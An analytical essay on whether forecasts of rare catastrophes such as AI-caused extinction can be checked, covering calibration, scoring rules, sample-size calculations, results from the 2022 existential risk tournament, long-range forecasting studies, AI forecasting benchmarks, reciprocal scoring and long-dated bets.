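In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra asked whether a forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of events. They imagined the forecaster playing a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the sequence.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, some sequence of weather can make the forecasts badly calibrated. For example, suppose it rains whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Then it rains every day the forecast is 20% and never when it is 80%. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, gives a version in which each day's weather is random, but the chance of rain differs from the forecast.

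Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, even if an opponent picks the weather, provided the opponent can't see each random draw before choosing. One way is to track how each percentage has performed. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, but on less than 41% of the days when she said 41%. She then picks between the two at random for her next forecast. A wet day would worsen the record of the 40% forecasts but improve that of the 41% forecasts, and a dry day would do the reverse. If she weights the draw properly, she can keep both errors small in the long run.

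She can do this without knowing any meteorology, using only a list of her past forecasts and what happened. A good calibration record alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands what causes the events. But the method needs a long series of outcomes to learn from, so this doesn't show that anyone could fake a record on AI catastrophe the same way.

### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more specific worry about *tail risks*, the risks of very unlikely events with very large losses. Suppose forecaster A gives AI extinction a 1% chance, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that A's record is no reason to prefer A's estimate, because A might be slightly better on everyday events and still exaggerate rare ones enormously. They conclude that such exaggeration "is simply empirically undetectable".

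They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. Each answers a different set of questions, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G knows them too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probability is 0.2%, F says 0.2% and G says 1%.

F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million questions under the log score, and around a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. A footnote explains that F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the difference in expected score is tiny, while luck makes the scores vary a lot from question to question. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it takes a huge number to reduce it enough for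 F's advantage to stand out.

The reasoning is correct for the chosen set-up. It uses only orders of magnitude, and including the constants makes the conclusion look even stronger, with about 2 billion questions for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

But the set-up has F and G answer different questions, which makes the comparison much harder than it needs to be. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. Otherwise, one forecaster may do better because her questions were easier. Atmospheric scientists sometimes adjust for this with a *skill score*, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast. If the reference in the rain table is the colleague's constant 40%, the first forecaster's skill score is about 0.58, because her Brier score is about 58% lower than his. Gneiting and Raftery note that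 skill scores are generally improper, though for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

Asking both forecasters the same questions is simpler. When F and G both say 37%, they get the same score whether or not the event happens, so luck on that question can't put either ahead. This removes all the noise from 99% of the questions.

### The same thought experiment with the same questions

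Redoing the calculation this way, with Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions unchanged, gives very different results from those in their essay. We only need to look at questions whose true probability is below 1%.

Under the log score, F's average advantage on such a question is about 0.0025. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores, which measures how much luck moves it on a single question, is about 0.05. Over n questions, the total advantage grows in proportion to n, but the luck grows only in proportion to the square root of n. For a 95% chance of F finishing ahead, the total advantage must be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total. This gives

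n = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080.

Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, so F and G would need about 108,000 questions in total.

For the Brier score, the earlier proof gives F's expected advantage on a question with true probability p as (0.01 − p)². This averages 0.0000333 between p = 0 and p = 0.01, and the standard deviation of the actual score difference is 0.000577. The same formula gives about 810 questions in the tail, or 81,000 altogether.

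| Rule | Different questions (their estimate) | Different questions (with constants) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier score | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

The figures in the last column are approximate. The 1.645 comes from a bell curve, which is only a rough fit here because about five of the thousand or so rare events would happen. Correcting for this raises the totals to roughly 140,000 and 100,000. With or without the correction, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned a rare event.

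Narayanan and Kapoor's version describes a real problem. If one person has spent years forecasting elections and another has forecast earthquakes, we can't easily tell from their separate scores which of them exaggerates small probabilities. But forecasting tournaments usually put the same questions to everyone, and Metaculus's Peer score, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, compares people with others who answered the same question.

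A thousand questions about rare events is still a lot, and the number rises as the probabilities fall. If G's minimum were 0.01% instead of 1%, the same calculation would require about 100,000 questions with true probabilities below 0.01%.

### Counting events that didn't happen

G also exaggerates only mildly. When G forecasts 1%, the true probability averages 0.5%, so G is too high by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about forecasters who exaggerate by orders of magnitude, who are much easier to detect.

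Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right each time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result is therefore evidence against the 1% forecasts, though it doesn't prove them wrong. If the true probability of each event were one in a million, the chance of this result would be about 99.97%.

We would need about 30,000 events without a single occurrence to test a stated probability of one in 10,000. In general, the number is about three divided by the probability.

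For this test, we only have to count how many events a forecaster put at about 1% and how many of them happened. We don't need a scoring rule, and we don't have to suppose that each event has a "true" probability. Dawid doubts that such a probability has a practical meaning for a single day's weather.

The choice of scoring rule can matter with A and B, though. Suppose A gives each of 300 events a 1% chance, B gives each of them one in a million, and one event happens. Lower scores are better under both rules. A's total Brier score is about 1.01 and B's is about 1.00, so B does slightly better, even though an event he thought nearly impossible happened in only 300 tries. A does much better on the log score, with a total of 7.6 to B's 13.8. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the Brier score is a poor tool for judging forecasts of rare events, and the log score is much better here. If none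 of the 300 events had happened, B would have won under both rules.

The requirement that the events be independent is important. If a forecaster predicted whether an AI system would cause a deadly accident in each of 300 cities, all the accidents might depend on the same fault in that system. The fault either exists or doesn't, so we might learn little more from 300 cities without an accident than from one.

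The events must also be comparable to the one we care about. We could collect 300 possible coups, bank failures and dam collapses that a forecaster put at 1%, and find out whether she exaggerates those risks. But we would still face the reference class problem of deciding whether coups and dam collapses are enough like human extinction from AI for the result to carry over. This is a better objection to the track records than the trillion questions, and it would apply even if we could quickly tell F and G apart.

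### Does the log score encourage high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score pushes forecasters to give rare events higher probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. They say this penalty is one reason Metaculus uses the log score. They argue that because no forecaster has a precise estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, the rational choice under this score is to report the higher end of her range.

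A forecaster might think the probability of some disaster is either 0.01% or 2%, and find the two equally likely. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, her expected score is best if she reports the mean of the two values, about 1%. She is in the same position as someone tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, one with a 0.01% chance of winning and the other with a 2% chance. Before the toss, the chance of winning is halfway between these figures, at 1.005%.

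The table gives the extra penalty that she should expect if she reports something else, added up over 1,000 such questions.

| Report | Extra log penalty | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 36 | 0.10 |
| 0.14% | 11 | 0.07 |
| 1.005% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.10 |

So she does worse by reporting the top of her range than by reporting the mean. The asymmetry that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is real, since reporting the bottom of the range instead of the mean worsens her expected log score about twelve times as much as reporting the top does. If she could choose only between 0.01% and 2%, she should choose 2%. But she can choose any number, and 1% is her best choice under both the log score and the Brier score, which treats errors in both directions alike.

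Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would work better for a forecaster who cares more about avoiding a disastrous score than about getting a good average. She might say 2% when she believes the probability is lower, to avoid a very bad score if the event happens. But that would reflect her attitude to risk, and her expected score would be worse than if she had reported her actual belief. Narayanan and Kapoor also wonder whether forecasters respond to scoring rules at all when a question won't resolve for decades.

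In a footnote to their essay, they write that a proper rule elicits a single number, but a forecaster's belief is often a wide range. The rule gives her a reason to report the mean of that range, though her "true belief" might better correspond to the median, the value she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low.

The forecaster's mean can be much higher than her median. Suppose she adds a third possibility to 0.01% and 2%, their *geometric mean* of about 0.14%, which is roughly 14 times the lower value and one-fourteenth of the upper. If she finds all three equally likely, her median is 0.14% but her mean is about 0.72%, five times higher. Someone who hears "0.7%" might think she considers that a typical value, when she gives a two-in-three chance that the right figure is 0.14% or less.

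The mean is the probability at which she should be willing to bet, so it isn't an exaggeration. But it depends heavily on the highest values she takes seriously. In the example with two possibilities, almost all of the 1% mean comes from the 2% value. If she lowered her confidence in that value from one half to one tenth, her mean would fall to about 0.2%, even though her range would still run from 0.01% to 2%.

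A critic who wants to challenge her 1% should therefore ask why she gives the 2% so much weight. She can help by publishing the range and weights along with the mean. As with Alexander's fair and biased coins, readers can't tell from the number alone how much new evidence should change it. A forecaster who is sure of 1% and one who is torn between 0.01% and 2% would get nearly identical scores on this question, but only the second would gain much from research into which figure is right.

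## Whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophe

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so defenders of catastrophe forecasts cite forecasters' records on elections, wars and prices. They assume that the skills behind those records will also help in forecasting extinction. This is plausible up to a point, since weighing evidence carefully is useful on almost any subject, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, a doctor who is excellent at diagnosing pneumonia may be no better than her colleagues at predicting the next pandemic.

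People who design forecasting tournaments have doubts too. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risks. Forecasters wait too long to find out whether they were right, and early events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then worked on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get around these problems.

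### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written explanations. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For events after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because the outcomes would come too late to use for scoring.

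A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these median estimates:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
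| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030, the experts' median is 200 times as high, at 1 in 5,000 compared with the superforecasters' 1 in a million.

Forecasts varied widely around these medians in each group, and one participant gave AI extinction a 22% chance. The superforecasters' median depends heavily on who is included. Ten of the 88 who forecast AI extinction didn't complete a survey after the tournament, and without them the median tournament forecast falls from 0.38% to 0.225%. The same comparison includes 21 of the 29 AI experts, with a median of 2% instead of 3%.

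Some readers took the published confidence intervals as a sign of agreement. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noticed that the upper ends of the intervals for total extinction risk were only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that the intervals were for the median forecast. If 60 of 100 people say 1%, 20 say one in a million and 20 say 30%, the median is 1%. It would probably stay at 1% in a repeat survey of another 100 people from the same population, even though many of them disagree enormously.

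The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19%. A commenter suggested that experts who spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world must be unusually open to strange ideas, and may also be more open to arguments for high risk. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat 3% as the view of AI researchers in general.

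### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, with a financial reward for persuading people, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had changed the other group's views much. We might expect some of the experts to have moved towards the superforecasters' numbers if the superforecasters' records were a good reason to trust them about extinction, or the superforecasters to have moved if the experts' knowledge of AI were more important.

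Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely when an outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

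Some participants had simpler explanations. One said he spent about 90 minutes on a forecast and then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He described his team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that anybody changes their mind about such a complicated subject in a comment thread, and wished the organisers had set up calls.

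Both explanations could be partly right. Slow feedback and hasty notes would make it hard to persuade people of anything, but they don't explain why the worried participants were extreme only about the long run, or why people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Those people may have thought governments cope badly with every kind of danger, or just been pessimists. An engineered virus and a runaway AI system have little technology in common, so the pattern suggests that some of the disagreement had nothing to do with AI.

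### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

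However, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

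A good score on such questions is weak support for an estimate of extinction risk, because someone who followed the no-change rule and always predicted that nothing dramatic would happen would have done well in the tournament. That person would also give extinction a probability of zero, and the forecast would be scored as correct every year unless extinction occurred.

The forecasters made their most noticeable mistakes about AI. This table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three *benchmarks* (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

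| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95 on the Brier scale for that question, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84, which is also very poor.

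Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. The experts overestimated climate technology by more than the superforecasters did, which helps explain how the two groups could be equally accurate overall although the experts did better on AI.

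### What a correlation of zero can show

The researchers had hoped to use these outcomes to judge the long-run estimates. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low probabilities of extinction, that would have been some reason to prefer low probabilities. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates to believe.

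A sample of this size can't rule out a modest relationship. If all 169 participants were included and the measured correlation were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.15. For 30 AI experts alone, it would run from about −0.36 to 0.36.

Luck weakens the test further, because a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck should be unrelated to views about extinction. If luck accounts for two-thirds of the variation in scores, the observed correlation between score and belief would be about 0.58 (√(1/3)) times the true correlation between skill and belief. A true correlation of 0.26 would then appear as 0.15, at the edge of the interval for 169 people. Several questions also depended on the same events, such as the rapid improvement of language models, so the 38 outcomes contain less information than 38 independent ones would.

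A more basic difficulty is that people who disagree about extinction can agree on the questions used to score them. The tournament's organisers found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If Maya gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and Tom gives it 0.1%, but both give a 20% chance of an AI system winning the Olympiad by 2025, they will get the same score on the Olympiad question whatever happens. A thousand more questions of this kind would show whether Maya and Tom are good forecasters, but not which of them is right about extinction.

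Maya and Tom might disagree about whether people could control an AI system much more capable than any that existed in 2025. A question about 2025 has little bearing on that, so they needn't be evading the issue. To make progress, they would have to find a near-term event that one of them thinks is much more likely than the other does.

The tournament result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for questions about catastrophe. Skill might carry over even if the data are too noisy to show it. But anyone who tells us to trust accurate forecasters should be able to say what those forecasters believe, and in the tournament the accurate forecasters didn't consistently favour high or low estimates.

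Evidence from outside the tournament is no clearer. A commenter on the announcement named several forecasters with excellent recent results, including Samotsvety (the team in Alexander's example), and said that most of them give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people who share those forecasters' concerns are more likely to notice such forecasters.

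### Errors about capability and errors about harm

A critic of the superforecasters could ignore the overall scores and look only at the AI questions. The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by factors of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. We can't multiply these factors together, which would give about 65 to 1, because the results weren't independent: the same advances in language models helped with all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

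The wider record of forecasts about AI is better than these four questions suggest. Some critics claimed that Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were "near chance". Metaculus replied in its own analysis that this was true only for a small subset of questions, or if a Brier score of 0.207 counts as no better than tossing a coin. That score is about 17% better than always saying 50%, a real but modest improvement.

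The tournament's misses on AI have several possible explanations. The forecasters stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they may not have foreseen how much money and talent would go into language models. That would be one large mistake about investment. They may instead have had a general prejudice against dramatic claims about AI, which could also have lowered their estimates of extinction risk. They were optimistic about carbon capture, which suggests that any such prejudice didn't extend to technology as a whole.

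A third possibility is that test scores rose faster than the abilities people care about. Companies compete on benchmarks and can train models on problems that resemble the test. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the Metaculus question on human parity. If they are right, errors in forecasting exam scores are a poor guide to errors in forecasting AI's effects on the world.

Even if a forecaster was definitely wrong about AI capabilities, that doesn't settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, and a 1% chance that AGI causes extinction if it arrives. Her overall estimate of extinction from AGI is 0.2%. If she learns that AI is progressing much faster than she thought, she might raise the 20% to 100%, but her overall estimate would rise only to 1% unless she also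 changed her mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

The survey after the tournament allows a rough test of this with real forecasters. Hadshar reports what participants said when the organisers told them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
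| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption made the superforecasters more than four times as worried. But the experts became more worried too, and their estimate for 2100 was still six times as high. So disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. (The comparison is approximate, because the last two rows asked about extinction in general and defined it less precisely.)

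The rest of the gap comes from beliefs about harm, some of which the participants explained. Those who gave low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them all. They also expected people to fight back and AI to improve security as well as weaken it. Those who gave high estimates argued that an AI system might use biological or nuclear weapons, and that it would need to succeed only once. A gold medal in mathematics provides very little evidence about any of these claims.

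Capability can still affect harm. Some participants argued that if AI improves suddenly, people will have few chances to find and correct mistakes in how it behaves. On that view, the unexpectedly fast progress since 2022 is a reason to raise the conditional estimate too, though how far depends on whether faster AI also means faster safety research.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another serious mistake about capability, but we still won't have observed what AGI does to people.

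### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

We could learn more about long-run skill if people had kept good records of old forecasts. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review of past forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, found little to learn from them because many were too vague to judge and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

In 1988 and 1997, as a minor part of a larger project, Tetlock asked specialists in politics for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

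The researchers chose events that are rare but not too rare. Forecasters estimated how likely each listed country was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, war between states or agreement between states. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

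On nuclear weapons, the experts did better than specialists from other fields, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They were better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which accounted for almost all of the difference. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The experts even beat a rule that used the true frequency of yes answers, which nobody could have known in advance.

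Expertise made no detectable difference in forecasts about borders, where the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering steps to build a bomb are better understood than the political causes of a border change.

The study is small and has many flaws, as the researchers admit. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them nuclear experts. They spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who believed the chance was 3% had to say zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also say they deliberately picked questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Still, the study is some evidence that people can forecast skilfully over 25 years when they understand the steps that lead to an event.

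The most relevant part for extinction is a question about nuclear war. In 1997, Tetlock asked how likely it was that somebody would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened between 1997 and 2022, so the experts scored better for the first two periods. Their record is little help in choosing between the two groups' estimates for 2047 or 2097, though, because those estimates are almost the same.

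The agreement about 2097 may come from poor arithmetic. If the risk is the same every year, the non-experts' average answer of 18% over 25 years implies up to about 55% over 100 years, but they said only 42%. The experts' 11% implies up to about 37%, and they said 40%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people often underestimate how quickly risk builds up over time. Perhaps the non-experts would have stayed well above the experts if they had worked out what their 25-year forecasts implied.

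The experts' better record also depends on a single outcome. If a nuclear attack had happened between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score on the war question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can't tell from one run of history whether the experts understood the risk or were lucky. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of no attack in 25 years.

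A forecaster who gives a very low probability to AI catastrophe is in the same position. Each year without a catastrophe improves her record only slightly, because a forecaster who gives 1% a year also expects most years to pass without one. The nuclear experts at least knew roughly what a country must do to build a bomb and had seen several countries do it. Nobody has seen an AI system cause human extinction, and researchers disagree about the steps that would lead to it.

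### AI systems as forecasters

One way to get longer track records is to have AI systems make the forecasts, as AIRO does. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. Nobody knows the answers when the AI systems submit their forecasts, so a system can't score well by having already read the answers.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd, but not a group of top forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI models had matched superforecasters.

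Other forecasters dispute the claim. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer different ones. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the matter, but the problem it raises is the same one that arose with forecasters F and G. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to solve this problem by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, this allows a fair comparison between forecasters who answered completely different questions, but the comparison is fair only if the difficulty estimates are good.

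*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different objection. Some ForecastBench questions give the forecaster the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so a system could do well on them by repeating the price. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price. If we tested 500 forecasters with no special skill, about 25 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found no forecaster that clearly beat the price. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

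Some of the earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, argues that these claims are unreliable because information about the outcome can leak into what the system reads. In one example with 177 questions, a model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952, and improved to 0.0934 after the researchers rescaled its probabilities.

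Even if the best AI systems match superforecasters, it matters on which questions they do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sports with the mostly geopolitical questions in Metaculus's contests between AI and people. Good human forecasters improve on always guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points in sports and 0.13 in the Metaculus contests. Their advantage over that guess can be about three times as large on one subject as on another, and nobody knows how large it could be for extinction.

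An AI system can answer far more questions than people can, so it could forecast the thousands of rare events needed to test its small probabilities, which a human team would struggle to do. But the events would still have to be independent and comparable to an AI catastrophe. On an ordinary market question, the system can start from a price that many informed people helped set. For extinction, the nearest substitute is the opinion of people like the tournament's participants, whose two groups had median forecasts that differed by a factor of eight.

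## Scoring forecasts that will not resolve

A scoring rule works only if somebody is there to apply it once the outcome is known. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to do so, and this changes which forecast scores best.

### When only survivors keep score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of extinction is q, and she reports p. If people survive, her Brier score is p². If they don't, nobody works out her score, so she loses nothing. Her expected penalty is

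(1 − q) × p² + q × 0 = (1 − q)p².

The proof that the Brier score is proper relies on the penalty of (1 − p)² when the event happens, and extinction removes that penalty. A forecaster who reports a probability p of extinction but believes it is q then has an expected penalty of (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever she believes. If she is certain of extinction, the expected penalty is zero for every report. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 90% likely gets her best expected score by reporting 0%, and so does one who thinks it is impossible. The log score fails in the same way, because its expected penalty becomes −(1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also smallest at p = 0.

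Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. Let s be the probability that, after such a disaster, somebody still scores the forecasts and the forecaster is alive to care. Her expected penalty is then (1 − q)p² + qs(1 − p)², and her best report is

p = qs / (1 − q + qs).

If she believes 10% and s is one half, she should say about 5%. An organiser who knew s could correct for this by promising to multiply the penalty after a disaster by 1/s, which is 2 here. This correction works for any s above zero, but not for extinction, where s is zero.

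The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38% rather than zero, perhaps because they cared about the truth or their reputations. But an organiser who relies on those motives can't claim that the scoring rule made the forecasts honest.

### Predicting other forecasters

An organiser can instead score each forecast against other people's forecasts, which exist today. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong track records and splitting them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question honestly and well, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth.

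Rewarding forecasters for agreeing doesn't by itself guarantee serious work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, anyone who switches alone loses the prize, so nobody has a reason to switch. Karger and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that the others know somebody does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

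They also consider a forecaster who has found a useful article in an obscure language. She should ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for June 30, 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. About a third competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another third competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest entered a lottery whose outcome did not depend on their forecasts. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for those scored on accuracy, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group.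 On a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, scoring on accuracy worked slightly better than scoring against the panel.

So people seem to try about as hard when predicting experts' forecasts as when predicting oil prices. But each question came with a link to historical data, and participants could expect the panel to use similar data, whereas no such data exist for extinction.

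In a tournament in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how the totals would change if the government immediately adopted various policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government doesn't adopt. The teams worked separately, yet their rankings of 13 policies by predicted lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

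The forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two teams may agree because both understand the problem or because both have read the same epidemiological models, and we can't tell which from the correlation. Later research on the policies gave the forecasts mixed support. A European study found, as the forecasters had, that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

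In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has done well on questions like these. They doubt that it would work for extinction, because it assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to predict one another's answers. Since the 2022 tournament published its medians, forecasters can do this more easily by starting from the published number and adjusting it slightly.

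Suppose she privately believes the probability is 5% but expects the other group's median to stay at 0.38%. If she cares only about the prize, she says 0.38%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about the truth, and if she gives the two aims equal weight, she says about 2.7%. If many people reason like this, the next tournament will produce a similar median and a narrower range, and readers may mistake that for growing agreement.

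Organisers could measure how serious this is by showing half the participants an invented "previous median" for a question that resolves next month, and seeing how far reciprocal scoring moves their forecasts towards it.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who bets that humanity will die out cannot collect after winning, but the other side can pay in advance. In a January 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030.

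If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and expects to pay back 200(1 − p), where p is the probability that AI wipes out humanity in time. He breaks even when

100 = 200(1 − p), so p = 50%.

By this calculation, Yudkowsky expects to gain from the bet if he puts the probability above 50%, and Caplan expects to gain if he puts it below 50%.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate, because the bet is also a 13-year loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If a person values $1 in 2017 as much as (1 + r)^13 dollars in 2030, the break-even probability is 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

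| Annual interest rate after inflation (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
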